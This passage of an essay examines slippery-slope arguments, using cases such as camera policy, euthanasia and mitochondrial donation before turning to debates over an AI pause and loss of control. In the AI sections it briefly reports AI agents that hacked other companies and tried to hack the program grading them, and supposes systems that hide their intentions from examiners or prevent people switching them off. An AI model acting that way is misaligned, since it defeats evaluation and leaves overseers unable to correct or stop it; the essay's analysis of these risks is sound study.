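This scheme is a good test of whether people could consistently stop after the first step. But people often go further than any principle commits them to, and most policymakers worry about that. Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, also doubts that all slopes involve vagueness, and points out that some depend on changed attitudes and others on effects that build up. It seems more useful to ask how a particular slope is supposed to work than to insist on one scheme for all.

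### Volokh's mechanisms

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses a much broader definition in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision that someone might like materially raises the chance that others will later make one that the person opposes. The definition doesn't require a grey zone, a catastrophe or even a long sequence.

Volokh argues that the people who make a later decision may not want to draw the line where people would draw it today, and he describes several ways in which one decision can lead to another. His argument makes it less convincing to reply, as critics of slippery-slope arguments often do, that people can draw a line later if they need to.

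The first step can make the second one cheaper. Suppose a city is considering street cameras, and 20% of voters don't want any. Another 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets 56%, which Volokh assumes is enough to pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, their cost is no longer an objection, and 60% vote to add face recognition. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about what they most opposed, although nobody's attitude to surveillance has changed.

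Laws can also change attitudes. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from Congress's ban that it is dangerous. People who get used to red-light cameras may conclude that the government is allowed to record anything that happens in public.

Other steps are too small for most people to notice. If a legislator proposes banning .50-calibre rifles, which few people own, most voters won't spend time on the question. A series of such bans could add up to a ban they would have opposed if someone had proposed it all at once.

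A decision can also change who has political power. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against it. If compulsory safety classes then discourage people from buying guns, and the share of owners falls to 40%, only 47% oppose the ban, so it can pass even though opinion within each group has not changed.

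These figures are invented, so they show only that such slopes are possible. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope from her commission's action on cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. She was wrong about where policy was heading, but the first measure may have had little to do with the second, since many places have banned smoking in restaurants without first restricting cigarette machines.

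### Experiments on category boundaries

Corner and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 psychology students at Cardiff University. In the first, students rated how convincing they found slippery-slope arguments about identity cards, euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a shop and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. Students gave higher ratings when the outcome seemed more likely and when it was worse, as they would if they were weighing expected harm.

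The second experiment tested one way a slippery slope might work. Students read about a Finnish scheme that protected land from development if the land had an unusually high number of large animal species. The scheme had already accepted places with 224 and 259 species and rejected places with 114 and 149. Of the students who had to classify a new place, half learned that the scheme had also accepted a place with 194 species, and the other half learned that it had accepted one with 218. They then decided whether a place with 179 species qualified.

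Of the 15 students who had seen the example with 194 species, 11 said yes. None of the 15 who had seen the example with 218 did. This makes sense if people compare a new case with the nearest known ones, because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149 but closer to 149 than to 218.

The other 30 students rated an argument that the place with 194 or 218 species should not be protected, because the place with 179 would then get protection too. The argument scored 4 on average when the first place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So students found the argument more convincing when the two numbers were closer, which was also when other students were more likely to take the step it warned against. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) reports that a longer 2011 paper by the same researchers found that people's judgements depended on how likely the steps seemed and how much the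 first action and the final outcome had in common.

The classification result is striking, but it comes from 30 students who classified imaginary Finnish countryside using an unfamiliar category that they had no reason to care about. It also covers only one step. People who strongly oppose an outcome may defend a boundary more firmly than these students did.

### The arithmetic of a long slope

Suppose six further steps separate a first decision from the feared outcome. If each step has an 80% chance of following the last, the chance of reaching the outcome is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% per step, it is about 1.6%. The outcome can therefore be unlikely even if every step seems fairly plausible. But a 26% chance of catastrophe may be a good reason to refuse the first step. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also stress that each step only has to make the next more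 likely, not inevitable.

The calculation is correct only if each figure is the chance of a step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*:

P(outcome) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose half of all countries have a permissive public, and each of six measures independently has a 90% chance of passing there. In the other half, each has a 10% chance. Any one measure then passes in 50% of countries, and multiplying that figure across all six suggests that 1.6% of countries would pass them all. The actual share is about 27%, because a country that passes one measure is probably permissive. Its chance of passing a second is 82%.

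Dividing a path into more steps can make it look less likely than it is. Suppose a step has an 80% chance of happening, and someone splits it into five smaller ones. Each should then have a chance of about 96%, but people hesitate to give such high figures. If they say 90% each time, the combined chance falls to 59%. A critic could make almost any prediction look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

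A detailed path also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If one route has a 26% chance of leading to the outcome and a second, independent route has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 41%.

Even a correct probability for the outcome doesn't show whether the first step is a mistake. What matters is how much the first step raises that probability:

increase = P(outcome if people take the first step) − P(outcome if they don't)

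Suppose the feared outcome would do 100 units of harm, and the first step would bring 10 units of benefit. If the outcome has a 20% chance without the first step and a 26% chance with it, the step adds 6 units of expected harm, so people should take it. The total expected harm after the step is 26 units, which is more than the benefit, but 20 of those units are expected even if people refuse. Volokh also points out that refusing might provoke a political backlash that brings about the feared outcome.

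Comparing places that took the first step with places that didn't can be misleading. In the example with two kinds of country, 53% of those that pass the first measure also pass the other five, compared with 6% of those that reject it. This gap arises because all six depend on how permissive the public is, even though the first measure has no effect on the others. Van der Burg similarly argues that growing acceptance of informed consent in medicine could be a symptom of a wider respect for personal choice rather than the cause of later social changes.

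### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

In February 2015, British MPs voted to allow doctors to create babies with genetic material from three people. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause painful and often fatal diseases. Doctors can prevent a mother from passing on these faults by using healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

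Opponents of a vote to approve a procedure called it the first step towards "designer babies". The Economist replied that approving one procedure "does not mean automatically approving others". Walton thinks the opponents' argument fails as it stands, because it leaves out the steps between the vote and designer babies. That seems right, but The Economist's reply is also weak, because the vote could have made designer babies more likely without making their approval automatic.

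A better version of the opponents' argument would have three further steps. Parliament would first allow doctors to edit the DNA in an embryo's nucleus to prevent serious disease, then to reduce the risk of common illnesses, and finally to choose traits such as height. Parliament might plausibly take these steps because parents who carry other genetic diseases could ask why they don't deserve the same help, and because the line between preventing illness and improving a healthy child is unclear.

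Suppose these steps have chances of 40%, 50% and 30%, each given the earlier ones, so the chance of designer babies is 6%. If rejecting mitochondrial donation had cut the first figure to 35% and left the others unchanged, the chance would have been 5.25%. With these invented numbers, the vote added only 0.75 percentage points. Opponents who think it added much more need to explain why.

British law also drew an unusually clear line. It lets doctors replace mitochondria only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and forbids them to implant an embryo whose nuclear DNA they have altered. Parliament would have to pass a new act to change that. But opponents had one reason to distrust the line. The government had adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only nuclear DNA and so excluded mitochondrial donation. If ministers could redefine one term to permit a procedure,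 they might do so again.

By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births after mitochondrial donation, and editing embryos for reproduction was still illegal in Britain. This is evidence against a fast slope, but ten years is too short to rule out a slow one. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Rejecting the British proposal would probably not have stopped him.

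### Euthanasia in the Netherlands and elsewhere

Van der Burg describes two accounts of how euthanasia developed in the Netherlands. Many American doctors, lawyers and ethicists believed that the Dutch began in 1973 by tolerating euthanasia for dying patients who asked for it and were suffering unbearably, and then abandoned these conditions one by one. Most of their Dutch counterparts saw a long public discussion that started with the easy cases and moved on to harder ones, such as psychiatric patients and severely disabled newborns. Van der Burg prefers the Dutch account and compares it to a winding road. He suggests that people who trust doctors are less likely to see a slippery slope.

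Taking each feared outcome separately helps to get beyond these impressions. One fear was that doctors who were used to ending lives at patients' request would begin to do so without one. Dutch researchers have regularly surveyed doctors about large samples of deaths, and the table gives their results as percentages of all deaths. The Dutch law that formally permits euthanasia took effect in 2002.

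| | 1990 | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia at the patient's request | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Life ended without an explicit request | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Euthanasia became much more common, while doctors ended fewer lives without an explicit request. This is good evidence against the feared slope, though the surveys began only after euthanasia had been tolerated for years and can't show what doctors did before then. The share of patients whom doctors kept deeply sedated until death also rose, from about 8% in 2005 to 18% in 2015. If some of those doctors meant to hasten death, the figures in the second row of the table are too low.

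In 1998, four years before Belgium legalised euthanasia, doctors in Flanders ended patients' lives without an explicit request in 3.2% of deaths. In 2007 the figure was 1.8%. Legalisation may not have caused the fall, since care for dying patients was also improving, but the 1998 figure shows that the ban hadn't prevented the practice.

Another fear was that more and more kinds of patient would become eligible, and this has happened in some places. Dutch doctors reported two cases of euthanasia for psychiatric suffering in 2010 and 138 in 2023. In 2024 the Dutch government also began to allow doctors, under strict conditions, to end the lives of incurably ill children aged one to twelve, who can't legally make the request themselves.

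Canada's law changed faster. In 2016 its parliament legalised assisted dying for adults whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec judge ruled in 2019 that this limit violated the rights of other patients, and parliament removed it in 2021. Volokh predicts slopes of this kind, because a court that applies an equality rule may decide that a government can't help one group and refuse another. But if the first step was the Supreme Court ruling that led parliament to act in 2016, the wider law was arguably already implicit in it, because that ruling hadn't limited the right to people who were dying. Oregon, by contrast, has required a prognosis of six months or less since assisted dying became available there in 1997.

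The Dutch surveys give little support for a slope to killing without consent. Eligibility has widened in some countries, though others have avoided this. People also disagree about whether wider eligibility is bad. Someone who thinks that a patient facing decades of unbearable suffering has at least as strong a claim as a dying one will see Canada's change as correcting an injustice. Hinton adds that doctors may never have followed the principle behind many of these arguments, that they always try to preserve life, because they already withheld treatment that would only prolong a dying patient's suffering.

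### Critical questions for slippery-slope arguments

In 2017 Walton published five critical questions, most of which ask about missing or weak links in the sequence. Hinton objects that four of them only request information and don't test the argument. These questions are harder to answer without putting the argument at risk:

1. What exactly are the first step, the feared outcome and the steps between them?
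2. What would drive people from each step to the next?
3. Why couldn't they stop or turn back later?
4. How likely is each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened?
5. How likely is the outcome if people refuse the first step?
6. Is there a clear line, and would the people making later decisions have reasons to respect it?
7. How bad is the outcome, and would the people who eventually chose it agree?
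8. Could people take the first step and make the later ones harder?

The person who makes the argument should answer the first two questions before anyone else has to respond. Walton points out that a critic who relies on a clear line doesn't need to know exactly where it will be, because courts often settle vague rules case by case. But the critic should give some reason to expect the line to hold.

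The last question matters because fear of a slope can make people reject a good proposal. Volokh suggests that a city could buy street cameras that don't work with face-recognition software, so that adding face recognition later would still be expensive. Similarly, gun owners might be more willing to accept registration if the constitution protected their guns from confiscation.

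## The slopes feared in the AI debate: to a permanent ban, and to loss of control

Both sides of the AI debate warn of a slippery slope. Opponents of a pause fear that a short one would become a permanent ban, which only a police state could enforce. Supporters fear that people will keep making AI slightly more capable, and keep handing it slightly more work, until they can no longer take back control. The two warnings are compatible, and both fit Walton's scheme fairly well.

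| Premise | Slope to a permanent ban | Slope to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Governments adopt a temporary pause. | A company trains a slightly stronger model, or an organisation gives AI one more job. |
| Sequence | They extend the pause, perhaps several times. | Competitors do the same, and everyone goes a little further. |
| Grey zone | Nobody has agreed how much evidence of safety would be enough to end it. | Nobody knows how much capability or delegation is too much. |
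| Initial control | At first, governments could simply let the pause lapse. | At first, people can switch the systems off or do the work themselves. |
| Loss of control | Ending the pause comes to look too dangerous, and enforcing it takes more and more surveillance. | The systems resist correction, or society can't function without them. |
| Catastrophe | People live in a worldwide police state without the benefits of advanced AI. | Humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over its own future. |

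### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a detailed case for the first of these fears in 2023. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no government intervention. A fifteen-year ban that ended when researchers solved alignment would count, and the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would very nearly count. So it would be a mistake to quote Barnett's figure as the chance of a permanent ban, let alone of a police state.

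The figure also combines three routes. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law from the start, extend a pause meant to be temporary, or regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it in practice. Only the second is a slope from a short pause to a long one. To assess that slope, we need to know how much a short pause would raise the chance of a long one, but Barnett doesn't estimate this. If the chance were 20% without a short pause and 35% with one, the pause would add 15 percentage points. It could add much less, because Barnett expects people to demand stricter rules anyway as AI improves.

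Barnett describes three things that could keep a pause going. Nobody currently has a way to prove that a new AI system is safe, since it might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. People who want to protect their jobs, or who simply dislike change, might also defend a ban that others had introduced for safety. And chips and algorithms would probably improve during a pause, so lifting it could make AI far more capable almost overnight. The longer the pause lasted, the bigger this jump would be, and the more reason governments would have to delay lifting it. This third problem seems the most worrying because it gets worse with time, though a government could reduce it by lifting the pause in stages.

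Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also notes that an agreement to halt is easier to design than an agreement about when to restart. To approve new systems, an international body would have to evaluate their safety, and countries might have to show one another their algorithms and other secrets. They could halt first and work out the terms for restarting later, but a halt that wasn't fully effective might not give them much time.

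Bostrom adds that people may keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. The people in charge will probably be neither very old nor very sick, so they could personally wait for decades, and by then others who could also wait would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about cases where one dominant power or an international body decides the timing. He also thinks a government ban that came out of a mass movement against AI would be more likely to become permanent than one that officials had introduced for practical reasons.

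### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The details support this classification better in some cases than in others.

| Moratorium | What followed |
|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists agreed in 1975 to resume most of them under safety rules. |
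| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | The state made its five-year ban permanent in 2002. |
| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. |
| Health reports from a US genetic testing company, 2013 | The regulator allowed one in 2015 and more in 2017. |
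| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and announced a new one in 2025. |

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

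This moratorium had several advantages. It covered a short list of experiments, and the people who called for it wanted to do that kind of research themselves and had planned a meeting to decide what to do next. Researchers could then test their fears directly, for example by checking whether weakened laboratory bacteria survived outside it.

The 2013 case ended for a similar reason. The US Food and Drug Administration had told 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA until it showed that they were accurate, and the company was able to collect that evidence.

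Gain-of-function research can make a virus more contagious or deadly so that scientists can learn how an epidemic might start. Barnett counts the 2014 pause in funding for this research among those that ended quickly, but it lasted more than three years. Flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, and it lasted a year. So a pause can last much longer than planned without becoming permanent.

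The test ban is a poor example of a temporary measure that became permanent, because the moratorium collapsed first. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and the United States followed within weeks. The treaty came two years later, after new negotiations, and still allowed underground tests.

Germany looks like a much better example, but its moratorium on the oldest reactors may have contributed less to its nuclear phase-out than the timing suggests. Days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government ordered those reactors to close for three months, and by the summer parliament had voted to phase out nuclear power. But an earlier government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. Long-standing public opposition probably explains both the moratorium and the phase-out.

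The cloning case supports Barnett best. California's ban had an expiry date, which legislators removed before it arrived. Few people urgently wanted to clone a human being, and many thought it wrong in itself, so no safety experiment would have satisfied them. US limits on editing embryos show another way temporary rules can last. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in an annual spending law, renewed each year, to block the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

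These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often moratoria become permanent, but they suggest that a moratorium is more likely to end if powerful people want to resume and everyone knows what evidence would let them. Companies and governments stand to gain enormously from AI, so powerful people would clearly want to end a pause, but at the moment there is no shared understanding of what evidence would let them.

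### Whether people would restart

Katja Grace thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people in the future are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also suspects that those who fear a permanent halt trust their own generation to act sensibly but not later ones, and would make huge sacrifices to make the decision themselves. Grace adds that the opposing view seems so strange that this picture may be missing something.

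Grace may have overlooked that people can remember a technology and still not build it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s. Strict regulation was one reason, along with high construction costs and cheaper alternatives. Grace could reply that coal and gas could do the same job as nuclear power, while nothing else could do what superintelligence might. That makes a pause of several centuries hard to believe in, but a forty-year pause is still believable, and for most people alive today it might as well be permanent.

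If a pause ended the investment boom, as wolajacy fears, it would cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding that could prolong the pause without any law. As evidence that investors are easily frightened, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Enforcing a pause prolonged this way would take no surveillance, since people can't train models they can't afford. But AI went through similar slumps in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and funding recovered both times, even though researchers had far less to offer investors than they do now. A one-year pause that frightened off investors might therefore delay AI by a decade, but a loss of funding gives little reason to expect a permanent ban.

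Some supporters of a pause want it to be long. Alexander hopes a worldwide pause would last for decades, and mentions the possibility of steps to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. Someone who agrees won't be persuaded by a warning that a short pause might become a long one. Other proposals include a condition for restarting. Irving would have a company resume training if others didn't join it, and Lifland would have the United States resume if talks with China failed. These conditions apply only when a pause fails, so they leave open how a successful one would end, which is the case Barnett is worried about.

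### Whether a long pause would need a police state

Barnett bases the last part of the slope on the falling price of computing, which has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware would cancel the increase within seven to ten years. Algorithms may improve even faster. One estimate, which Barnett calls very uncertain, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. He also thinks it may eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023.

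Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $1 billion when a pause begins, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and the amount of computing needed halves every nine months. After ten years, training the same system would cost about $6,000. Inspectors can find a billion-dollar data centre, but governments would have to watch an enormous number of people to stop everyone who could spend $6,000.

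The result depends heavily on whether progress continues at its old pace during the pause. Much of the money and talent would presumably move to other industries, and governments could restrict chip production, which relies on a handful of companies. If both kinds of progress slowed to a fifth of their earlier pace, the system would still cost about $90 million after ten years, and only a large organisation could attempt it. Barnett answers that people improve algorithms mostly through small experiments and shared ideas, so a government would have to police what most people regard as free speech to stop them. That seems right about a complete stop, but a slowdown might be enough for a pause of ten or twenty years.

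Critics of this argument point out that people once expected the control of nuclear weapons to require a world government. In 1961 Bertrand Russell called for a world authority with overwhelming military force. Instead, countries signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and let inspectors into their civilian plants. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and there is no worldwide tyranny.

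This is good evidence that ordinary institutions can hold back a dangerous technology for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI, because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are still hard to make and a bomb can't be copied like a file. The treaty also failed to keep nuclear weapons out of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Humanity has survived those failures, but it might not survive one superintelligence with the wrong goals, so an AI ban might have to be much stricter. Barnett has accepted that existing institutions might manage a fifty-year pause through ever-tighter regulation, but thinks a thousand-year pause would take something more drastic. The police state is therefore a much more distant danger than the word "slope" suggests.

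Governments could also give up on enforcing a ban. Barnett claims only that a pause would fail in the long run without a police state. He mentions that countries can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, and that any country that broke an AI ban could become immensely rich. But these are reasons to expect a ban to collapse rather than lead to a police state. Carlsmith similarly warns that as algorithms improve, chips outside the controls become more powerful, which could limit how long a pause lasts. So cheap computing makes a permanent ban both more oppressive and less likely.

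Suppose a temporary pause has a 40% chance of lasting more than ten years. If it does, ordinary enforcement has a 50% chance of breaking down, and if that happens, governments have a 20% chance of responding with a police state instead of giving up. The chance of the whole sequence is then 4%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the true figure is much higher should say which step they think is more likely.

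Nora Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a worldwide pause worked, though Belrose thought it probably wouldn't, and put the existential risk from misaligned AI at only 1–2%. On those figures, a successful pause would do much more harm than good, even if it removed all the risk from AI. It could still be worthwhile for someone who puts that risk at 50%, as Irving does. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that it was.

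### Bostrom's list of failures

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Two of them together make up Barnett's slope: a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, and the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism.

Most of the others are simply arguments from negative consequences. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork that did nothing about the real dangers. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to them. A pause could cause a recession, which might make people more inclined to fight over what was left. Some campaigners could become violent, and AI companies could unite to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. During a pause, the world would also remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped with, including misuse of existing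 AI.

A critic can't add these fourteen possibilities together, because some of them exclude others. If research continues in secret or in other countries, the pause has failed to stop AI, whereas a pause that becomes a permanent ban stops it for longer than intended. A strict worldwide ban is also much more likely to become permanent than a pause by one leading company. So before using the list against a proposal, a critic should work out which failures that proposal makes likely.

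### Small steps towards loss of control

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty to halt progress towards it. They argue for stopping early partly on the grounds that nobody can predict at what point more capable AI becomes dangerous. If they are right, AI developers are in the same position as Alice in Walton's heroin example.

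A run of safe steps can be misleading. Suppose that one of the next twenty increases in capability will put AI beyond human control, and that each is equally likely to do so. The first then carries a 5% risk. If the first ten turn out to be safe, the eleventh carries a 10% risk, though by then many people would have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated.

The example assumes that the danger lies somewhere in those twenty steps, but uncertainty about where it lies can't establish that. Someone who says that nobody can locate the threshold also has to accept that it may be very far away, or that better safety methods may move it. People can still measure what share of AI research AI systems do by themselves and treat a sharp rise as a warning.

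The draft treaty would replace the unknown limit with a firm one by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than companies have used for many existing models. Barnett gives the same figure for what might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The cap would therefore not be sufficient if algorithms kept improving, and the draft also restricts research that would help people build superintelligence. These restrictions are meant to prevent a slide into loss of control, but Barnett thinks such controls on research would lead to a police state.

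People could also lose control without any single model being dangerous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Vredenburgh explains accumulative risk by comparing it to a financial crisis. Over several decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so small failures caused little alarm and didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock could spread through the whole system.

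This comparison helps show how a danger could grow while everything seemed fine. It gives less support to the claim that people couldn't recover, because governments rescued the banks in 2008 and then tightened the rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests that researchers could try to develop similar tests of how well society would cope with failures of AI.

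Vredenburgh also explains why a precautionary rule may not help. Suppose governments forbid any decision that carries at least a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each decision to build or use a new AI system adds 0.1%. Each decision complies with the rule, but after 52 of them the total risk has passed 5%, and after 200 it is about 18%. The precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to judge the decisions one at a time or together. One solution would be to limit the total risk and count each new system's risk toward that limit, as long as somebody could estimate the amounts.

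### Gradual disempowerment

In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might be unable to turn back even if no AI system ever rebelled. Companies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would need people less and could ignore them more easily. Changes in one area would reinforce those in another. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence the law, and people without jobs would find it harder to resist.

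Oil states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxes, and many such governments pay little attention to what their citizens want. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are another counterexample, since politicians court them for their votes even though they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has ever tried to remain a democracy when it needed hardly anyone. That reply is fair, but it means the most important step in their argument has no close precedent.

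The evidence that people will keep delegating to AI is much better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its next generation. He warns that AI systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Each company has a strong reason to hand over more of its research to AI, because a company that refused would probably fall behind.

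### Whether people would intervene in time

A common reply is that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. They could refuse to train a system, keep it away from important infrastructure, or shut it down at the first sign of trouble. In a 2025 paper on popular arguments against existential risk from AI, Torben Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument.

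Shared causes affect the reply as much as they affect a slippery-slope argument. Suppose people have a 30% chance of stopping the danger at each of ten checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the probability of failing at all ten is about 3%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that fierce competition, or AI systems that hide their faults, will cut people's chance of stopping the danger to 2% at every checkpoint, and that otherwise their chance is 58% at each. The average is still 30%, but the probability of failing at all ten is now about 41%.

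The reply succeeds only if people recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and are willing to act. If risk built up gradually, there might be no checkpoint to recognise. Vredenburgh points out that an accident might prompt a ban on dangerous systems, but a society that slowly grows more fragile may have no accidents until it is too late.

The incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were a checkpoint of sorts. The group of AI agents that hacked other companies also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He responded by calling for slower progress, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Some bank supervisors similarly work inside the banks they oversee.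 Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators have since started work, and that the White House has recommended similar steps to other companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

So people noticed the danger and acted on it, which supports the reply, but they didn't stop. Amodei wants companies to spend more time on safety while they keep training stronger models. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

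### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A company can answer the loss-of-control argument by announcing where it will stop. Anthropic did this in 2023, when it published a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

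That may have been a good reason. Alexander and Decker make much the same case against unilateral pauses. But the loss-of-control argument depends on whether competition would lead sensible people to move a line as they got closer to it, not on whether people behave badly, and that is roughly what happened here. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This promise is weaker than the old one because Anthropic itself will judge later whether it applies.

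Anthropic has kept other commitments, such as its policy on safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. The difference seems to be that extra safeguards slow a company down slightly, while a unilateral pause could make it lose the race. If this is right, promises to stop will be least reliable when stopping matters most, unless a law or an agreement makes competitors stop too. One company's example is too little evidence for a broader conclusion, especially as outsiders can't tell whether the old policy would ever have required a pause.

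The same episode counts against the slope to a permanent ban. The company found its promise to pause easier to drop than to keep, because its rivals were still racing. Competitors outside a pause put pressure on everyone inside it to resume, so Barnett's argument is much stronger against a worldwide treaty than against a pause by one company or one country.

### Which premises are weakest

In both arguments, the early steps have the best support. Governments have extended moratoria and let temporary rules become permanent, and AI companies are building stronger systems and delegating more tasks to them. Both slopes also have real grey zones, because there is no agreement on what evidence would end a pause and nobody knows how much delegation is too much.

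The weakest premise in both cases is that people couldn't turn back. Democracies have repealed long-standing bans, such as American prohibition of alcohol, and a pause that became very unpopular would have powerful opponents from the start. A worldwide police state might be able to crush them, but Barnett's argument for expecting one depends on governments choosing ever-harsher enforcement when they could give up. Nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of AI, but there is at least a specific reason to think it could happen, since a sufficiently capable system might prevent people from switching it off. A law can't prevent its own repeal, although the officials who enforce it might try to.

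How much the first step matters depends on who takes it and on what terms. If one company declines to train its next model, others will probably train something similar, so its decision barely changes the risk of losing control. The same decision by all the leading companies could change that risk a great deal. A three-month pause at one company hardly affects the chance of a permanent ban, but a treaty with its own inspectors and no end date might raise it considerably.

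Both sides could also design their first step to make the later ones harder. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", meaning that humanity should have the option to hold AI back if stronger evidence of danger appears. That would let development continue for now without relying on promises that companies may drop. Supporters of a pause could include an expiry date, but California's legislators removed theirs with an ordinary vote. A better law might lapse unless a large majority renewed it. It might also require the regulator to publish, before the pause began, what evidence would end the pause.

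## Weighing opposed arguments: a full worked case

An argument can hold up well against its own critical questions and still be weaker than the opposing argument. The exchange between Dan Hendrycks and Max Hodak about pausing AI is short enough to work through in full.

### What Hendrycks and Hodak said

Hendrycks and Hodak spoke on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours earlier. Hodak co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation.

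Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but said AI companies had blocked them for years. He concluded that "we're going to need a more blunt intervention", and proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The pause would exempt voice models and other narrow systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable, fixing their security weaknesses and helping to protect critical infrastructure.

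Hendrycks thought the recent midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that this gave politicians room to act. He also said that the leading companies, apart from Google, had very few people working on healthcare, and that some had one or none.

Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### The two arguments written out

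With the missing premises supplied, the pause argument (A) runs:

1. Training ever larger general-purpose models carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Companies have blocked narrower rules for years.
3. Pausing the largest runs would reduce the risk and give companies time to make existing models safer.
4. People would give up fairly little, because narrow models and existing services could continue.
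5. So governments should pause the largest runs indefinitely.

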